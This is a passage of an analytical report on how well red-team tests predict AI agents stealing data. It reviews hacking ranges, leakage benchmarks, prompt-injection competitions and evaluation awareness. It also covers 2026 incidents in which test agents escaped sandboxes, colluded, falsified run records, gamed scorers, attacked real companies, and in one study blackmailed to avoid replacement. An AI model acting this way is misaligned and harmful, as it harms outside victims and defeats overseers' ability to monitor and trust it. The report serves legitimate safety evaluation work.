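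The study also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where a model works from a command line and earlier actions affect later ones, splitting helped only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, splitting lowered the scores of three of the newer models. The researchers did not make this comparison for hacking. AISI's 30-million-token minimum for The Last Ones suggests that ten runs of 10 million tokens would almost certainly produce no thefts there, whereas one run of 100 million might.

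The researchers call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and general-purpose methods. They didn't build special tools for each test, add a separate program to check the model's work, or let an agent pursue several lines of attack and keep the best, all of which an attacker could do.

### Why fixed budgets understate newer models more

An agent needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An older model's results change little, because the model would have failed those tasks anyway, but the limit may stop a newer model from finishing the tasks that older models can't do.

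AISI measures the effect of a larger compute budget using a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget on its short hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the strongest models, it rose from about two hours to 14 hours. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher at the larger budget.

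AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit to compare new models with old ones, and it says that results under the limit understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit.

A developer that tests every new model with the same small budget may overestimate its safety margin. Suppose each model, given 10 million tokens, completes one more stage of the theft than the last. The developer may conclude that it has several releases left before the theft becomes possible. But if each new model also makes better use of a large budget, the margin is shrinking faster than the tests show.

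### Failures that more tokens may not fix

Agents can also fail for reasons other than a shortage of tokens. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving through a simulated network in two scenarios. They took the most successful run from each combination of model, scenario and level of human guidance, and used five language models to judge what had held the agent back. The most common answers were poor planning, mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, and failure to change course after an error.

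With a larger budget, an agent might recover from such errors or keep repeating them. Lohrasbi and colleagues didn't vary the total budget, so they can't say which would happen. No human checked the diagnoses, either. AISI similarly cautions that, in its own tests, a stall on The Last Ones doesn't show whether the agent lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

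A developer can help readers judge its failed tests, at least somewhat, by reporting how each run ended. Of the failed TerminalBench runs that received feedback in the June study, 39% had used up their tokens and the rest had started repeating the same answers. If most of the insurer's 300 runs ended at the token limit, they provide little evidence about whether the agent could steal the records. They are better evidence if most ended with the agent repeating itself and plenty of tokens left, though only for the tools it had.

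### Ranges without defenders

The completed runs are also limited as evidence because The Last Ones has no security staff watching the network, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alerts. UK AISI and CAISI also point out that its builders deliberately included a route to the data, so an agent that spends 100 million tokens searching is looking for a route that is guaranteed to exist. From the April tests, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

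AISI has since removed some of these limitations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. The range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Success did not require removing any data, although an intruder with that control could probably access it.

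OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all its 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is above 78% with 95% confidence. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A red team that stopped at 10 million tokens would probably have missed this ability too.

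Zero Energy is still easier than many real networks. Its computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off one Windows protection because that protection didn't work well in the simulation. A fault in the set-up let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results.

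Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result if those targets lacked the gaps in Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra also scored only 52% on Irregular's tests of evading detection, a skill that matters little on a range that no one is monitoring.

A larger budget may also help less against a defended network. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, which would give a security team almost two days to notice it. Neither range measures how often a team would. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders. Until they do, a developer can treat a well-resourced agent's failure on an undefended range as fairly good evidence that the same set-up would fail on a similar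 network with defenders, but can't estimate real thefts from a success.

Even a reliable finding that a model fails a test soon goes out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every run on Zero Energy. In Irregular's simpler simulations of network attacks, it had an average success rate of 94%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%. A developer who compared the two models only on those simulations would have had little warning that Astra could take over the hardened network and Sol could not.

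## Tests of office agents that leak, are hijacked or act on their own

An agent attacking The Last Ones has to break into a network before it can steal anything. The insurance company's email agent is already inside the network, so it could leak customer records without any hacking skill. The company would learn little about that risk from a test with a larger token budget. It needs to know whether the agent will send records to the wrong person by mistake, because an outsider tricked it, or on its own initiative.

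### Leaks by mistake

The joint exercise by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes had two rounds. Baek, Noh and colleagues describe the second in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (June 2026). Each institute wrote six office tasks, and none of the 12 involved an attacker.

In one of Singapore's tasks, the agent writes welcome emails to new employees, using files from the people they are replacing. The files contain useful handover notes, but also passwords, health information and an API key. In another, the agent arranges a meeting with an outside firm and sends everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes it works from mention that its own company is considering suing that firm. Korea's tasks are more about publishing, such as copying settings from a private code repository into a public one or writing public help pages from internal support records.

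Each institute built its own testing software and ran all 12 tasks ten times with each of three large models, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user. The same model, given different instructions, also judged the complete record of each run, including the agent's emails, so it could catch leaks that the agent didn't mention in its final reply.

The report identifies the three agents only as A, B and C. A run counted as fully correct if the agent met every condition for completing the task, and fully safe if it met every safety condition that came up. The table combines the two sets of tasks.

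| Agent | Institute running the test | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A | Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B | Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B | Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| C | Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| C | Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

The best agent, B, was both fully correct and fully safe in fewer than half of its runs.

These failure rates include more than data theft, because an agent could also fail on safety by opening records it didn't need, even if nothing left the company. One broken condition was enough to fail a run, and the agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety conditions, depending on the agent, the tasks and the software. The institutes also deliberately placed sensitive data where the agents would come across it, which most of the insurer's emails won't do. The insurer therefore can't estimate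 thefts by multiplying these failure rates by 10,000 emails.

Agents often mishandled data while completing the job. In Singapore's runs, agent A was fully correct 54% of the time and fully safe 49% of the time. If correctness and safety were unrelated, it would have achieved both in about 26% of runs, but it did so in only 19%. Five of the six rows in the table show a similar shortfall. This is partly because some tasks were easy to complete but hard to complete safely. In one, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. On Singapore's software, agents A and C handled the inquiry correctly in all ten runs but broke at least one safety condition every time. Agent B broke none and was still fully correct in eight runs.

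Agent B's record also shows that a clean result can be misleading. On Singapore's six tasks, it met every safety condition in all 60 runs on Singapore's software. By the rule of three, that would imply a failure rate below about 5%. But on Korea's six tasks, with the same software, it broke a safety condition in 22 of 55 completed runs. The 60 clean runs repeated six tasks ten times each, so they covered much less office work than 60 different tasks would have. If the insurer's copied office covers only refunds and onboarding, a clean test there is weak evidence about what the agent would do when asked to write a public help page.

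The testing software also affected the results. On Singapore's tasks, agent B was fully correct in 58% of runs on Singapore's software and 35% on Korea's, although the two institutes had agreed on the tasks and the scoring criteria.

In the first round, which tested a different set of models, one model's incapability clearly looked like safety. Singapore AISI reports that the smallest model met only 7% of the task conditions on Korea's software. It met 60% of the safety conditions that came up, the same share as a larger model that met 59% of the task conditions. However, 82% of the smallest model's safety conditions never came up.

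An agent's own account is poor evidence of what it did. In the refund task, one agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its reply to the customer, and then reported that it had kept them private. Another agent said a payment had gone through while the web page still showed the payment form, then entered the flights in a calendar. In the onboarding task, agents several times guessed an employee's email address instead of looking it up, which could leak information by sending a routine welcome email to a stranger.

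### Errors by the judge and the simulated user

To check the judging model, people re-marked a tenth of the runs. In the first round, they had disagreed with it on 18% of the safety verdicts at both institutes. In the second, they disagreed on 0.5% in Singapore's sample and 4.7% in Korea's. This is a large improvement, but one wrong verdict can change whether a whole run counts as fully safe or fully correct. Three disputed verdicts out of 408 affected 8% of the runs in Singapore's sample, and Korea's sample had 18 disputed verdicts.

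Most of the disagreements between the judge and the human marker were about interpretation. One agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the secrets they contained, but it read only the titles. The judge passed it on safety and called its failure to open the issues an "effective protective measure". The human marker decided that the safety condition didn't apply, because the agent had never seen the secrets. The judge's reading is more dangerous for a safety case because it counts the run as a pass even though it never tested whether the agent would reveal the secrets.

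The simulated user could also spoil a run. In the flight-booking task, one agent said it couldn't find the booking details, and the simulated user invented them, including a confirmation number. In another run, the simulated user offered to book the flight itself, so the agent never had to. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started behaving like the assistant, though these conversations generally recovered after a few turns. The institutes reduced such errors by giving the simulated user more background and telling it to keep to that information.

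### Hijacking by outsiders

In CAISI's January 2025 hijacking study, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, though the model tested is now long out of date. The red teamers developed these attacks in a simulated office, but the attacks also worked in the three other settings, including the bank. CAISI takes this to suggest that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the setting. The insurer therefore can't assume it is safe just because outsiders don't know how its office works.

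Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once, but about a fifth failed all 25 times. Repetition evidently helps a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others, and the average doesn't show which is true of data theft. In CAISI's tests, stealing the user's largest files was one of the less successful tasks on a single attempt.

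In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan opened this kind of testing to the public. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes worth $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to commit every type of violation they aimed for. They got agents to leak private information in 7.8% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly, and in 29.8% when they planted instructions in material the agent read.

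Those percentages are per session. Across all types of violation, attackers succeeded in 12.7% of sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million), probably because a session could contain many attempts. The insurer needs the rate per attempt if it wants to multiply by the number of malicious emails it expects, but the rate per session is closer to what it needs if it is counting attackers who will each keep trying.

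The organisers then ran a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attempt at each target behaviour caused a violation in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate approached 100% for most models.

The most detailed public figures from 2026 come from the later, 13-model Gray Swan competition that CAISI summarised. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

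In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its final reply also met the success criteria in about half of those. The most resistant models carried out the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. These rates are higher than the success rates and more relevant to the insurer, because stolen records are gone even if an employee notices the theft a minute later.

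Successes against each model increased roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. So after some 272,000 attempts, there was no sign of the plateau that Wei and colleagues want testers to reach before stopping. Participants often reused an attack that had worked, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that they kept finding new weaknesses.

Such reuse means that 0.5% can understate the chance that a malicious email will work, because the average includes the failed experiments that came before a success. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. At a rate of 0.5%, the insurer's 20 malicious emails would have about a 10% chance of at least one success. At 50%, the first two emails alone would have a 75% chance. The lower rate fits an outsider who has to experiment on the insurer's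 own agent, while the higher rate fits a criminal who has rented the same model and practised on a copy. An attack that works on the copy might still fail against the insurer's set-up.

In other respects, the competition made things easy for attackers, who could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. They didn't test attacks over several turns, in which an outsider could adapt to the agent's replies. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Many of the harmful actions had nothing to do with data theft, so none of these figures is a rate for stealing records.

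A red team can badly underestimate the danger if it borrows its attacks from tests of weaker models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Borrowed attacks also make it hard to judge progress. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of the selected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody had developed attacks specifically for Gemini 3 Pro, and developing attacks for a specific model is what raised the success rate in CAISI's study.

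Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, and the attackers' goals included stealing private data.

### Agents that act on their own initiative

An agent might also steal data without being told to. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested for this by placing 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a defence contractor uses the model to classify documents. The model has a goal that the contractor has since abandoned, and one of the documents mentions a competitor that still shares it. Anthropic checked whether the model would contact the competitor and hand over confidential documents.

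Every model leaked information at least some of the time, and leaks were more common when the model's goal conflicted with the company's new direction. This is strong evidence that current models can choose to leak, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in a real office. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few options other than failing at their goal or doing harm. It had also put the important facts close together, which may have made the harmful option unusually obvious. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

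By November 2026, Anthropic was running a test closer to everyday work. It put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

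Using a stray password is different from sending data to a competitor. The equivalent at the insurance company would be an agent using a colleague's login to open a customer's file that it couldn't open with its own. But an agent that ignores the limits on its access is harder to keep away from the data, so a fall from 39% to 3.1% would be very good news if it carried over to real work.

### What changes when the agent recognises a test

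A model that suspects it is being tested could distort any of these results, for example by doing badly on purpose, as the planted sandbaggers did. In the flight-booking task, one agent couldn't open the booking site, decided that it was in a demonstration, and made up a reservation instead of trying again.

Tests of an agent's own initiative are affected most when the agent suspects it is being tested. An agent that leaks a password by mistake may not have recognised it as sensitive, and suspecting a test doesn't necessarily correct that. In a hijacking competition, the attackers are real people trying to win, and if the agent is suspicious of their planted text, the same suspicion would protect it in a real office. But a test of initiative is meant to show what the agent chooses when it thinks the consequences are real, and it doesn't measure that if the agent thinks the documents and the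 competitor are invented.

There was already evidence in 2025 that models may behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In another scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it can't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by what the model stated rather than assigned at random.

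It has since become very common for models to recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that considers this possibility without believing it may still behave more carefully.

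A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of runs in which an agent suspects a test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and r₂ its rate in the others. The testers observe

r = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of runs and behaves badly in 3.1% of all runs. If all the bad behaviour came from the 4% of runs without suspicion, r₂ would be about 78%. If suspicion made no difference, r₂ would be 3.1%. The observed rate is compatible with any r₂ from 0% to about 78%. If the agent suspected a test in only half of its runs, r₂ could be no higher than 6.2%. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests by different organisations, so this is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

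How well the test predicts the agent's behavior in deployment also depends on how often the agent suspects a test there. If it suspected a test in 96% of its real tasks, it would behave in the office much as it did in the test. The test is misleading only if the agent can tell tests from real work, and we can't learn whether it can from a suspicion rate measured only in tests.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

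The 3.1% may mean that Anthropic trained a better-behaved model, or that Mythos 5.2 behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on which of these explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, whose conduct in a hacking test had affected real people.

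*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's system card that give some support to the first reading. Anthropic examined the models' internal activity during its behavioural audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Yet the two models had almost the same rate in the sandbox test, so Mythos 5.2's greater awareness didn't come with noticeably better behaviour. The comparison is loose, because the audits and the sandbox test used different scenarios and both models may have recognised the sandbox as a test.

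An informal experiment supports the second. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with an obvious but forbidden shortcut as bait. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably also applies to Mythos 5.2.

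Both readings could be partly right. Even without the added sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1. Better training may explain this, or Fable 5.2 may have recognised the bait without help. Adding the sentence removed most of the remaining cheating. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. However, peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and cheating on a programming task is quite different from stealing customer records.

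This experiment stands out because it changed what the model was told about the situation but kept the task the same. If a model behaves the same either way, its good conduct in tests is better evidence about deployment. If its behaviour changes, the size of the change gives some idea of how far off the test result might be. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic's system card reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes its behaviour, not even the direction.

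Adding a sentence to a test can make a model more suspicious, but not less. If Mythos 5.2 already suspects a test almost every time, telling it that it is in one may change little, and testers could wrongly conclude that it behaves the same in tests as in real use. They would also need a version of the test that the model believes is real. The Singapore and Korean institutes found that more realistic data and tools help with this, but such a version becomes harder to build as models get better at spotting tests.

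Testers also can't simply rely on what a model writes about its situation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs at UK AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its written claims that its targets were simulated may therefore have been partly an excuse.

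Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The model has a reason to be careful if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but it may misbehave more if it thinks no real person can be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence then, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

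The insurer could compare the agent's test results with its record in real use. If the agent used a colleague's login in 3% of test scenarios and about as often in similar situations at work, its awareness of the test probably didn't affect its behavior much. But the company will have that record only after giving the agent access to the customer database.

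## The 2026 tests in which agents reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Meta each disclosed that agents in their hacking tests had targeted real people or organisations. These incidents weren't planned as experiments, but they allow a rare comparison between what agents do in a test and what they do to live systems. The insurance company can't make that comparison before it deploys its agent.

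### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off its usual filters. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a service that OpenAI ran on its own network. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online.

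According to OpenAI's August technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents took login credentials, some internal data, rows from private datasets and four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol took part on a smaller scale.

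METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. The benchmark's developers had not intended any task to be impossible.

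OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string that counts as proof of success, but they thought it wouldn't be enough because the scorer would also check how they had got it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, so the string would have passed. The benchmark could therefore have credited the agents with exploiting flaws they had not exploited, without recording their ability to break into a company.

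The agents' cooperation also undermines the usual calculation from clean runs, which assumes that each run is independent. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. A red team that tests one agent at a time would miss this. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own runs, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale. A developer who counts thefts by reading transcripts has to assume they are accurate.

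METR's counts are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the ExploitGym runs, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them.

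### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents, covering six of these runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

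In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. When the agents couldn't get the flag from the simulated company, they found the real one online and broke in. They obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the agent also downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users and deleted an account.

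In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's database. In the third, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into a real company's application. Anthropic describes the methods in all three incidents as basic.

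The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing. Some of the runs dated from April, and Anthropic found them only because it had kept the transcripts and reviewed them later.

Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September, which even the earlier search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems in January. Anthropic then extended its search far beyond its hacking tests, scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

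Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate depends partly on how many runs had a working connection and how often the agent got stuck on its intended target, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to attack a real company when it has the opportunity.

### How the models reacted to signs that their targets were real

In July, Anthropic found a comparison of the three models somewhat encouraging. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped after eventually concluding that its target was real.

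Later experiments were less reassuring about the research model and suggested that it may have stopped by luck. Anthropic replayed the run many times from the point where the model had stopped, and it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic adds that if the model's decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely.

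The research model's behaviour depended on whether it treated the target as real. The model stopped in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, but never stopped when the inserted statement described a simulation.

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than evidence that the company was real. Its answers to Anthropic described the company as real 89% of the time and its own access as authorised 75% of the time. In unmodified replays, it interacted with the real system 69% of the time. Adding a record of a years-old business barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were read-only. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

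Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain as an honest mistake. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then ran replays in which it made the internet look more obviously real just before the model committed to its plan. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the change. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

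In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents largely on the models' false belief that everything was simulated. In September it partly withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now describes the behaviour as a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no clear proof that Mythos 5 was knowingly misleading anyone. But when Anthropic told the model that the operators wouldn't see its answer, it admitted that it might be causing real harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.

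Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran other models through them. In one test, the model had a hacking task with no solution within the permitted scope. In another, it had a software job that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in software jobs |
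|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The tests reproduce the poor behaviour of Mythos 5, but they don't rank the models consistently. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, has a lower rate of bad behaviour in the hacking task than two newer models that Anthropic considers better behaved. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the order. Its automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

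In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Sometimes Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but thought the people were bots or actors. The models were right that they were in a simulation, so the rates don't measure how the models would treat a real company that they recognised as real.

### AISI and Meta

UK AISI's incident ran from 25 to 28 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own, and the institute published an account on 4 August. It had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

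The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the institute's technical report, notes that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. Prompt mistakes can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

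In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the incident is better evidence of what agents will attempt than of what they can steal. The institute's general-purpose security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour.

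Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs weren't independent trials. One agent left public offers of collaboration, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

UK AISI's overall rate, 10 runs in 122, is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's six in 141,006. Part of the gap exists because UK AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into someone's systems. The rest presumably comes from differences in models, tasks and internet access. A developer could cite either figure as the rate at which agents go out of bounds in hacking tests.

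Meta's disclosure came two days later and contains the least detail. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). According to CTV News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access, and Irregular described it as the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular notified Meta of the incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta has not named the breached company or identified the systems its model reached, so the case adds little to the evidence on data theft.

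The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's four cases reflect a problem in the supply chain for evaluations more than separate failures by four models. One partner built the tests in all four cases. The argument is a fair explanation of how the agents got online, so these cases and Meta's shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence about how often test environments leak. But it doesn't explain what the models did once they were online, which varied a great deal.

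### What carries over to real networks

Agents in tests took data from real organisations, so at least some of the ability that hacking tests measure is real. Nobody planted a route into Hugging Face, whereas The Last Ones contains a planted route to its data, so a sceptic could suspect that agents succeed there only because someone has left them a way in. To argue that a similar model couldn't steal data from a company, a developer would have to explain why the company was better protected than Hugging Face was in July.

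The Anthropic cases support a narrower conclusion. The research model scanned thousands of targets and got into one that happened to be vulnerable. This makes the model dangerous to the internet at large, but the insurer needs to know whether an agent could get into the insurer's own network, which may be much harder than finding a vulnerable one somewhere.

These targets also had defenders, unlike most cyber ranges. Hugging Face stopped the attack, but only after the agents had taken private data. The package registry's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, and a human maintainer rejected the malicious code. At least two of the companies that Claude broke into noticed nothing. These outcomes are too few and varied to give a detection rate, but they show that a range without defenders is not wholly unrealistic.

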